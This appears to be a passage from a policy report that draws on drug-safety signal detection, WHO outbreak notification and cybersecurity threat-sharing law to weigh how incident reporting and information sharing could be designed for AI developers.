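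The lower bound also shows why countries gain from pooling. Suppose the million reports were split evenly among four countries, so that each had 250 naming the tablet, 500 naming liver failure and three naming both. The expected number naming both would be 0.5 in each country, which gives a score of 1.8 but a lower bound of about −0.2. None of the four would flag the tablet, although together they would have the evidence. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, a study of bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug with a blood thinner, used VigiBase because the combination is uncommon and any one country would have had too few informative reports.

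Panajotovikj and Mestres used a similar score, the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the reaction's share of reports about the drug by its share of reports about all other drugs. For the tablet, this is 1.2 per cent divided by about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 6. They counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal only if the lower bound of the ratio was above 1 and at least five reports supported it.

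### Why a high score is not proof

A high score may reflect the patients rather than the drug. People who take heart medicines already have heart disease, so reports on those medicines will mention heart attacks whether or not the medicines cause them. FDAnews' *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse Drug Reactions* relays a WHO warning that news coverage and the extent of a drug's use can also influence the data. If a newspaper links the tablet to liver failure, doctors will probably report cases they would otherwise not have reported.

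Duplicate reports also inflate the score. A hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same patient. If six of the 12 reports are copies, removing them lowers the score from 2.3 to about 1.4. The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports in both VigiBase and FAERS, more than half of all FAERS reports, so adding the two databases together would count many patients twice.

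A real problem can also produce a low score. Suppose a mass vaccination campaign adds 100,000 reports to the database, 10,000 of them about liver failure. The expected count for the tablet rises from 2 to about 11 and its score drops to 0.1, although nothing about the tablet has changed. COVID-19 vaccines account for 13.9 per cent of all VigiBase reports, and Panajotovikj and Mestres left them out when looking for signals.

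So someone with medical training has to read the cases and check, for example, whether the liver recovered when the patient stopped the tablet and whether he was taking anything else. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects* says that the analysis often finds no link between the medicine and the suspected side effect.

### From a signal to a new warning

In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals and sent only 33 to its safety committee. About two-thirds of the 1,201 came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the rest came from medical journals. The agency closed 894 without further action. National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new wording in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a formal review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

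The formal review concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The committee had examined reports of older people who needed hospital treatment after vaccination, and the agency says EudraVigilance was central to that assessment. The European Commission then triggered the review. During the review, the agency advised against vaccinating people aged 65 and over, but it lifted that restriction in July 2025. Each regulator still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the FDA suspended the vaccine's US licence in August.

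Safety monitoring also produces new findings about old drugs. Doctors have prescribed the antipsychotic clozapine for decades and have long known that it can destroy white blood cells. In 2025, the committee assessed three signals about clozapine, all of which led to changes in the product information. One of them, a new aspect of the blood-cell risk, also led to a direct letter to health professionals.

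### The reports nobody files

Most side effects never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had counted reactions by some other method, and compared those counts with the number people had reported. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median was slightly lower, at 85 per cent, in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

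That review is twenty years old, and about 70 per cent of the reports in VigiBase have arrived since 2016. More countries have joined, populations have aged and people take more medicines, so the growth in reports does not show that people now report a larger share of reactions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines.

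The gaps also vary by region. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7 per cent of VigiBase reports came from the Americas and 1.6 per cent from the WHO's African Region, which has roughly 15 per cent of the world's people. A side effect that mainly affects African patients, or a drug used mostly in Africa, could therefore go unnoticed for years. In May 2026 the WHO's member states adopted a resolution calling for stronger monitoring systems, but the WHO cannot make countries with few doctors report more.

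Many reports lack basic information about the patient. Only 5.8 per cent of those in VigiBase include the patient's weight, which can matter a great deal for the dose, and only 53.8 per cent of those in FAERS include the patient's sex. The sources of reports also vary. Doctors file 70.5 per cent of Japan's reports, while consumers file 53.4 per cent of those in FAERS and lawyers file 2.5 per cent.

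Under-reporting affects the signal calculation less than these figures suggest, provided it is equal across all drugs and reactions. If people filed a quarter as many reports of every kind, the tablet would still appear with liver failure six times as often as expected. But there would be three such reports instead of 12, and the lower bound would fall below 0, as it did in each of the four countries. The analysts would probably still find the problem, but only after more patients had been harmed.

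### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Several American researchers want a similar system for AI. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, recommend a government-run system that requires developers to report incidents and allows users to. It would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, and the government would pass each report to the agency responsible for that kind of harm. The health regulator, for example, would receive reports of failures in medical products.

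Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the California report, make much the same case in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would also accept voluntary reports of less severe harms. They argue that agencies such as the FDA already have powers to recall products that contain AI but lack information about where the risks arise. California, New York and the EU have since made some AI incident reports compulsory.

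Both groups present reporting as cheap compared with licensing or audits. It is probably cheap for the companies, which pay only when something goes wrong, but it may not be for whoever has to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on compulsory cyber incident reports, although they expect the benefits to be larger. Gailmard and colleagues put the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget at $10 million.

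A harder problem is that AI has no agreed list of reactions. Medicines regulators code each reaction with a standard dictionary called MedDRA, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 of its terms in use across four databases. Without MedDRA, the "2,000 reports naming liver failure" in the example would use dozens of different phrases, and nobody could count them. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that there was still no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. If one user writes that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and another that it gave dangerous advice to a depressed teenager, an analyst has no rule for deciding whether to count both reports as the same kind of harm.

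Product names are just as important, and even medicines regulators have to work to get them right. The EU's product database has more than 1.4 million entries, and the European Medicines Agency corrected or recoded 84,358 drug names in incoming reports in 2025. Identifying the product would be harder with AI. A tablet sold today contains the same substance as it did ten years ago, but a developer can change a model overnight, and other businesses sell products built on it under their own names. A user who reports a faulty customer-service assistant may not know which model it runs on. An AI scheme would therefore need a register of models and versions, and businesses would have to disclose which one they use.

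The signal calculation does not need a count of uses, so an AI regulator with good names and categories could begin without one, but it would soon want one. If reports about a model rise from 10 a month to 40, the model may have become more dangerous, or it may have four times as many users. A medicines regulator can look at sales or prescriptions to tell the difference. AI developers have the equivalent figures in their logs but publish very few of them. In a 2024 index of openness, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 14 developers scored an average of 15 per cent for information about how people use their models and with what effects, the lowest average of any area. Usage figures are commercially sensitive, so developers are more likely to give them to a regulator than to one another, and a reporting law could require developers to submit them along with the incidents.

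## Disease outbreaks: independent alerts and the World Health Organization

VigiBase contains only the reports that member countries send in. For disease outbreaks, the WHO can also use news stories, messages from doctors and warnings from other governments, and it can ask the country concerned whether the information is true. It needs these other sources because a government that announces an outbreak may lose trade and visitors within days. SARS, a respiratory disease, infected 8,096 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. China's government waited more than two months to report it to the WHO, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress.

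SARS also pushed the WHO's member states to finish a decade-long rewrite of their outbreak rules, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The new rules, the International Health Regulations (2005), took effect in 2007 and bound 196 countries by 2020.

### What a government must report

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits nine people with a pneumonia that no standard test can identify. The hospital tells local officials, who tell the national government, which has 48 hours to assess an urgent event like this one. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), its main report on the pandemic, lists the four conditions that the government must consider:

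- the event has a serious impact on public health;
- it is unusual or unexpected;
- there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries; and
- there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

If at least two of the criteria apply, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. The nine cases are unusual and could spread through the port, so the government must report them. A few diseases, including SARS, smallpox and any new subtype of influenza, must always be reported.

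The government makes this assessment itself, so it can decide that only one condition applies and not notify the WHO. The Regulations therefore let the WHO start from a report by another source.

### How the WHO can act on other reports

The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the Regulations. If the port's government doesn't report the nine cases but a local newspaper does, the WHO may assess the newspaper's report. Before acting on it, the WHO must ask the government to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide any public health information it has. No international body can demand such a reply about an AI incident.

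The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. If a traveller from the port falls ill abroad, the government of the country she is in must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours of receiving the evidence.

The articles on notification and verification set no penalty for a late or empty answer, and they do not let the WHO send investigators into a country without its consent. They also give informants little protection, because the WHO must make the information it receives available to member states and may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A hospital doctor who reports to the WHO therefore has a much weaker promise of confidentiality than a pilot who reports to NASA.

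Governments themselves get more protection. The WHO generally cannot pass on what a government has told it until one of these is true:

- it has declared an international emergency;
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries;
- there is evidence that control measures will probably fail, or that the country cannot carry them out; or
- the movement of people or goods requires international controls at once.

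Within these limits, the WHO must send other states, in confidence, the information they need in order to respond to a risk.

These limits apply to information the WHO receives from governments, not to news reports. Once the WHO has shared a government's information with other states, it may also publish that information if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. A public alert from an independent monitor can therefore both lead the WHO to question a government and make it easier for the WHO to speak openly afterwards.

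### Six days around New Year 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent its hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. Someone leaked them online within minutes. Two doctors, Ai Fen and Li Wenliang, had separately shared a patient's laboratory report showing a positive result for SARS. According to the Congressional Research Service, the laboratory report alerted Chinese journalists to the notices' possible importance, and a business news outlet published a story the next morning.

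Just under three hours later, a user posted a machine translation of the story on ProMED, an open website for early reports of outbreaks. The International Society for Infectious Diseases runs the site from the United States. The post appeared at 11:59 p.m. on 30 December on the US east coast, which was about 1 p.m. on 31 December in Wuhan.

The WHO's own monitoring platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), then picked up the ProMED post. EIOS gathers possible signs of outbreaks from public sources, and WHO staff decide which to pursue. In this case, someone on ProMED had already done the first filtering by finding a Chinese story and putting it into English.

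The WHO learned of the outbreak in two other ways that day. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen the media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. In the afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin on 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China noticed.

According to WHO (2020), the organisation asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with a briefing on the first 44 reported cases. WHO announced the cluster on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it sent details to all member states through a restricted information system and published its first public notice.

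Accounts differ on whether China met the 24-hour deadline, which runs from the WHO's formal request for verification. China answered on 3 January. The Independent Panel says that the WHO first asked for information on 1 January but did not make its formal request until 3 January, in which case China was on time only because the formal request came later. Michael Ryan, who led the WHO's emergency work, said that the formal request went out on 1 January, which would make the answer about a day late. He also said that countries had 24 to 48 hours to respond, although the Regulations allow only 24.

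### What the monitors could and could not find out

The public alert was useful even before the WHO had verified anything. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. The WHO told all governments about the outbreak five days after the ProMED post, whereas China's first report of SARS had taken more than two months.

All three routes to the WHO began with the Wuhan health commission, so they were less independent than they look. The journalists drew on its leaked notices, ProMED and Taiwan drew on the journalists' stories, and the WHO's China office drew on the commission's bulletin. If the commission had written nothing down, or censors had stopped the leak, ProMED might have had nothing to translate. Monitors like these depend on local doctors, officials and reporters being willing to disclose information.

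Wuhan police made that less likely on 3 January, when they reprimanded Li for spreading allegedly false statements. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33.

The monitors also did much better at finding the outbreak than at finding out what it was.

| Information | When someone in China had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of unexplained pneumonia | By 30 December | 30–31 December |
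| A new coronavirus as the likely cause | Late December, according to the Chinese news organisation Caixin | 9 January |
| The virus's genome | 26 December, according to Caixin | 11 January |
| Spread from person to person | Signs by the end of December | 20 January, when Chinese experts confirmed it |

A leaked notice can reveal that people are ill, but doctors and laboratories have to supply the rest of the information. Several laboratories had sequenced the virus before the WHO received a sequence. A team led by Yong-zhen Zhang in Shanghai deposited its sequence in GenBank, a US database, on 5 January and posted it on an open website on 11 January. Other Chinese teams released theirs later that day. On 13 January, the WHO published a partner laboratory's protocol for a diagnostic test.

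The evidence on human-to-human transmission was harder to interpret at the time. On 14 January the WHO told journalists that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible", but it also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. The Independent Panel argues that the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people, since respiratory viruses often do.

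A simple calculation supports the panel. If an epidemic would cost a country 100 times as much as the precautions that would prevent it, the precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 1 per cent. A country that waits for clear evidence acts only when the chance is far higher. But governments may stop listening after frequent false alarms, so the argument is strongest for a fast-spreading respiratory disease and weaker for most other outbreaks.

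### Why the alarm did not produce action

The WHO's strongest alarm under the Regulations at that time was a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must consult the affected country and seek advice from a committee of experts before declaring one. If he and the country still disagree after 48 hours, he can proceed with the committee's advice, so the country cannot veto the declaration.

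The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly. Several members thought they had too little information to choose between the only two options, emergency or no emergency. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee had met again. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria on 22 January, which would make the declaration about eight days late.

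Most governments then lost far more time than that. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", when countries failed to grasp the danger or decided that waiting would be cheaper than acting. Many took concerted action only in March, after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Regulations did not contain the word "pandemic", and the WHO's use of it gave governments no new legal duty to act.

The panel studied 28 countries and found that those that acted early and comprehensively did much better than those that waited. It chose the countries partly by their results, to include the best, the worst and some in between, and some of the successful ones had learned from SARS, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed. But the comparison does show that governments with access to the same WHO warnings used them very differently. Countries' official readiness scores had not predicted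 which would do well.

According to the panel, open monitoring networks can spread news of an outbreak around the world in hours, while the Regulations require confidentiality, verification and a formal threshold before the WHO issues its highest alert. The panel concludes that the Regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action" and wants both detection and verification to be nearly instantaneous. Verification could be faster, but it also helps the WHO avoid spreading false rumours that could badly damage a country's trade.

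### What changed in 2025

Member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries and a year later for four that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. Any country could opt out of the 2024 changes.

Several amendments make information sharing a little more likely. Two of them change "may" to "should". A government that lacks the facts to assess an event should now consult the WHO, and the WHO should now inform other states when a country refuses its help during a serious outbreak. Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations.

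The amendments add a second level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. It applies when an international emergency involves a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and needs a coordinated response across governments and societies. This gives the Director-General a legal term for the situation he faced in March 2020. But the committee members who hesitated in January 2020 had lacked a lower level that they could use while the evidence was incomplete.

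The amendments did not change the 24-hour deadline for answering the WHO or the duty to seek verification before acting on an outside report, and they barely changed the confidentiality rules. They therefore do not address most of the panel's complaint about speed.

### The cost of telling the truth

Whether a government reports an outbreak depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. Suppose that announcing an outbreak costs a country 10 in lost trade and travel. If it stays silent and the outbreak fades unnoticed, it loses nothing. If someone exposes the outbreak, it loses the same 10, plus another 5 because other countries no longer trust it. The country therefore loses less on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is at least two in three.

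Monitors such as ProMED encourage governments to be honest by raising the chance that a hidden outbreak is discovered. Police who punish doctors for talking lower that chance. Other countries can also encourage honesty by reacting less harshly to reported outbreaks. If an outbreak costs only 5 in lost trade, and being caught hiding it still adds 5 for lost trust, the chance of discovery above which a government does better to report falls from two in three to one in two.

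The Regulations are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but the WHO's recommendations are not binding. When the WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, its committee did not recommend travel restrictions. The next day the US government announced that it would bar most foreigners who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days. Whether or not the ban protected Americans' health, it gave other governments a reason to fear the consequences of reporting outbreaks.

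### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Drug companies also depend on countries with an outbreak, because they cannot design a vaccine without the virus or its genetic sequence. The country that supplies these may not be able to afford the vaccine. Airlines that contribute flight data to ASIAS get back analysis of all the airlines' data, but a country that shares a virus has little use for another virus in return, so it asks for money, vaccines or the right to make them itself.

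States have already agreed to such an exchange for influenza. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, manufacturers receive virus samples and data in return for payments and commitments to supply products.

The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that provides for a broader exchange, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. The treaty promises to put access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits on an "equal footing", but leaves the details to an unfinished annex. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have settled the annex.

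The Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes the dispute as it stood in May 2026. Developing countries want companies and other users to register and sign enforceable contracts with the WHO. Users would have to set aside some vaccines, treatments and tests for emergencies, allow others to make them under licence, and make payments linked to revenue. Developed countries want pathogen samples and genetic sequences to be shared quickly and have resisted making such contracts compulsory. Some proposals would let users remain anonymous.

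In aviation, NASA hides who supplied a report so that pilots will keep reporting. Anonymous access to a virus database could instead make countries less willing to share sequences, because it would hide who took the data and make it hard for a country to show that a company had used its sequence and owed it anything.

The developed countries' concern about speed is reasonable, because the world's laboratories needed the coronavirus genome at once in January 2020. But laboratories and companies could register and sign contracts before an outbreak, so registration need not delay anyone when a new virus appears. Deciding what the contracts should require is harder, since a company that expects to give up too much of its output or revenue may invest less in vaccines. An exchange of AI safety data could face a similar dispute if outside researchers supply many of the findings and only a few large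 developers can use them.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 target and still had no consensus in July, the *Hindustan Times* reported. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) found the mood calmer in September but the basic terms still open. Countries had not agreed which pathogens to cover, whether to exclude influenza, or which laboratories and databases should take part. In November 2026 they recommitted to finishing the annex for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

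## Cybersecurity: legal protection for companies that share with rivals

A bank that has been hacked has a reason to keep quiet, because it may lose customers. But the attackers will probably try the same method on other banks, which could block it if they knew what to look for. Banks, power companies and many other industries therefore run centres that pass warnings between competitors. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits and competition law when they share these warnings, and limits how regulators can use the information. Some AI researchers and lawyers want similar protection for AI developers.

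### How a sharing centre works

American financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to create such bodies. The non-profit has thousands of members, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Unlike in aviation, the competitors pay for it themselves, through annual fees that rise with a firm's size.

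Suppose an employee at one bank opens an email attachment that installs a malicious program. The bank's security team removes the program and records the sender's address, the file's digital fingerprint and the server the program tried to contact. It sends these details to the centre, either under the bank's name or anonymously. The centre's analysts compare the report with others and pass it to the members. Their security teams can then load the details into their filters, though the centre has no power to make them do so.

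Anonymity works better among banks than it would among six AI developers. The useful details describe the attacker, so other banks lose little when the centre leaves out the victim's name. The centre also has thousands of members, so the details rarely reveal which bank sent them.

The sender can also limit who sees a report. Security teams around the world use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol:

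| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber + strict | Others in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | The wider community, such as other banks, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Warnings are most useful in the first hours. Suppose attackers send a malicious email to ten banks a day, and the first bank takes three days to notice. By then, 30 banks have received it. If the first bank then waits two weeks for its lawyers to approve a warning, another 140 banks will receive the email without knowing what it is. If the law let the bank's security team send the warning at once, most of those 140 banks could recognize the email when it arrived.

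Banks have less to lose from sharing than companies in many other industries. They compete on interest rates and service, and knowing the address of a criminal's server doesn't help them win customers. Members of a sharing group can still free ride, as Gordon and colleagues predicted.

### What the 2015 Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act became law in December 2015. Its main permission, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sender placed on the information. This gives some legal force to labels such as Amber, which are otherwise only a convention.

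Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, or the harm that an incident caused. The bank's three details all qualify. A defensive measure detects, prevents or limits a threat, as a filter rule that blocks the email would.

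Before sharing a report, the company must remove any personal information it knows the report contains that does not directly relate to the threat. It can do this by manual review or with software. The bank would keep the attacker's email address but delete the name and account number of a customer mentioned in the message.

No one can sue a company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the Act prescribes. When the recipient is the federal government, the company generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, though it may also discuss a threat with its own regulator. The protection covers only the sharing, so if the attackers stole customers' savings, the customers could still sue the bank over its poor security. A pilot who reports to ASRS can get more protection, because the FAA may waive the penalty for the mistake itself.

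The competition-law exemption allows companies to exchange indicators and defensive measures, and to help one another prevent, investigate or limit a threat. But the Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts, or to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning.

Information that a company gives the federal government is exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and rivals can't obtain it that way. According to the U.S. Code, the company also keeps any trade-secret protection and legal privilege it had. Agencies may use the information for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

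Regulators may use the information companies share when writing rules about the security of information systems, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. For example, if 50 banks report attacks through the same flaw, a regulator could require every bank to fix it, but could not use the reports to bring cases against those 50 banks for lawful conduct.

The Act does not require companies to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning. Companies that share are not entitled to anything in return. A private centre can set stricter membership rules, as ASIAS does, but the Act leaves collection and response to each company's judgement.

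### The government's own exchange

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to receive indicators from companies and pass them to other federal agencies in real time. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the Act, does this through a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants connect their systems to the programme and exchange indicators automatically.

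The department's inspector general has reviewed the programme several times. DHS OIG (2022) found that the number of federal participants grew by more than 15 per cent in 2019 and 2020, and the number of non-federal participants by 13 per cent, but that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Few participants shared their own indicators, and the agency had too few staff to recruit and train participants.

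The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, according to a later inspector general's report quoted by The Record. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent over the same period. The inspector general's explanation, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), was that a key federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the programme. The size of the fall in indicators suggests that this agency had supplied much of the data.

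FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes the other main criticism, a lack of outreach to companies. The agency had trouble recruiting and keeping participants, and had not worked out what the programme cost.

Other channels seem to have done better. According to MeriTalk, a joint review by several agencies' inspectors general concluded that the sharing of indicators and defensive measures across the government improved in 2021 and 2022. Automated Indicator Sharing, which was only one part of what the review covered, shrank in those years.

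The Act's legal protections were in force throughout the decline, so they were not enough to keep companies in the programme. Companies also have to receive something worth their staff's time, and the 2022 review had already found that the quality of the information was barely improving.

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for running its automated sharing programme once the Act expired. The report is dated 26 September 2025, four days before the Act was due to expire.

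### Two lapses and a series of short renewals

Congress had given the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when the president signed an extension to 30 September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes this extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December 2026. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

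The Act has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. Paul will accept a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials, whose work on online misinformation angered Paul.

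The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep that provision. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that a month later Congress had settled neither the defence bill nor the next spending bill, and that some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, and Paul will then lose his chairmanship, which may help a long renewal more than anything Congress does in December.

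There is little evidence on how the lapse affected sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged some organisations from starting to share, or others from sharing more. He also noticed fewer alerts from the federal agency, but attributed this to cuts in staff and funding.

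This is one person's impression, and his members had already built their systems and agreements. The lapses were also short enough that companies could expect Congress to restore their protection. Some lawyers were more worried. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that repeated short renewals leave companies unsure whether they can rely on the Act. A company deciding whether to spend two years building a sharing system needs to know what the law will be when the system is finished.

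The lapses could also affect newer programmes. The Treasury Department has started a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and government agencies find and fix software flaws quickly as AI makes such flaws easier to exploit. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said the programme depended on the Act's protections. These groups were lobbying for renewal, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

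### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with maximum fines of $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual (Collins, *Antitrust Law*). Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

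Companies can get into legal trouble by exchanging information even if they never openly agree on a price. Suppose two AI companies sell similar services to 100 customers, and serving each customer costs $4 a month. If both charge $10 a month, they split the customers evenly and each makes a monthly profit of $300. If one charges $8 and the other stays at $10, the cheaper company wins all 100 customers and earns $400, while the other earns nothing. If both charge $8, each earns $200.

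When neither company knows the other's plans, each does better to charge $8 whatever the other does, and customers get the lower price. If the companies show each other their planned prices and can respond before customers choose, each knows that its rival will match any cut. A cut would then reduce its earnings from $300 to $200, so both leave the price at $10 and customers pay more. In the example of safety reports at the start of this report, companies kept sharing only if they could see what their rivals were doing, and collusion on prices depends on the same visibility.

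In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines, including United and TWA, and the company that ran their shared fare database. It alleged that the airlines had posted future fares, watched how rivals responded and adjusted their plans until they matched. The airlines, which settled, had a legitimate need for the database because travel agents had to know what to charge, but it also gave them a way to negotiate fares with each other.

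Release plans are sensitive for a similar reason. A developer that knows its rival has nothing new coming until autumn can delay its own improvements or keep its prices up until then. A report of a software flaw usually reveals nothing of this kind. The rival learns what to repair, and customers of both companies are safer once it does.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce American competition law, said in a joint statement in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from information about prices, output or business plans. Congress still passed the exemption the following year. The statement was a guide to how the two agencies would probably act, but it did not bind the courts or prevent private companies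 and individuals from bringing competition cases.

The European Union has no general exemption like the one in the 2015 Act. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2023 guidelines treat exchanges of future prices between competitors as among the most serious restrictions of competition. In less obvious cases, companies must judge for themselves whether the information is commercially sensitive, how old and detailed it is, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

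EU law encourages some kinds of sharing. Its rules on digital security for financial firms, which have applied since January 2025, expressly allow those firms to share threat information within trusted groups, provided they follow competition rules. European banks that meet to share such information must therefore keep topics such as interest rates out of the discussion.

### Whether AI developers need an exemption

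In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues for clearer law. He says a developer may avoid useful cooperation because it fears an investigation, even one it would eventually win. He notes that Anthropic has asked for clarity on what competition law allows. He also points to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

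That evidence is weak. Anthropic's wish for clarity does not show that it gave up any project, and the companies could have left out unreleased models to protect their secrets. A company that would rather not share can also use competition law as an excuse. Still, the consequences of a mistake are serious enough for a cautious lawyer to advise against an exchange that is probably lawful.

Felstead suggests several remedies. The easiest would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to issue new guidelines that cover AI safety research. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000 and described some kinds of cooperation as safe. A group of developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though this takes more work.

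Felstead proposes that Congress extend an existing law on joint research to some agreements that limit output for safety reasons. That law ensures that courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and it limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Alternatively, Congress could add AI to the 2015 Act or pass a similar exemption for the risks of advanced AI models.

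The argument against an exemption is that developers can already share narrow technical findings, so the exemption would mostly help those who want to share something else. The reasoning of the 2014 statement applies equally to a flaw in an AI model and a flaw in a bank's software. Felstead himself accepts that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some safety information, with competition-law safeguards but no AI exemption.

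Critics have long made a similar case against antitrust exemptions in general. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review competition law, recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely, and only for conduct that would otherwise be illegal and that serves a purpose more important than competition. Exchanging a technical fix would not qualify, because it is already legal. A small group of leading developers could also use safety meetings to agree on who releases what and when, and an exemption would make that harder to punish.

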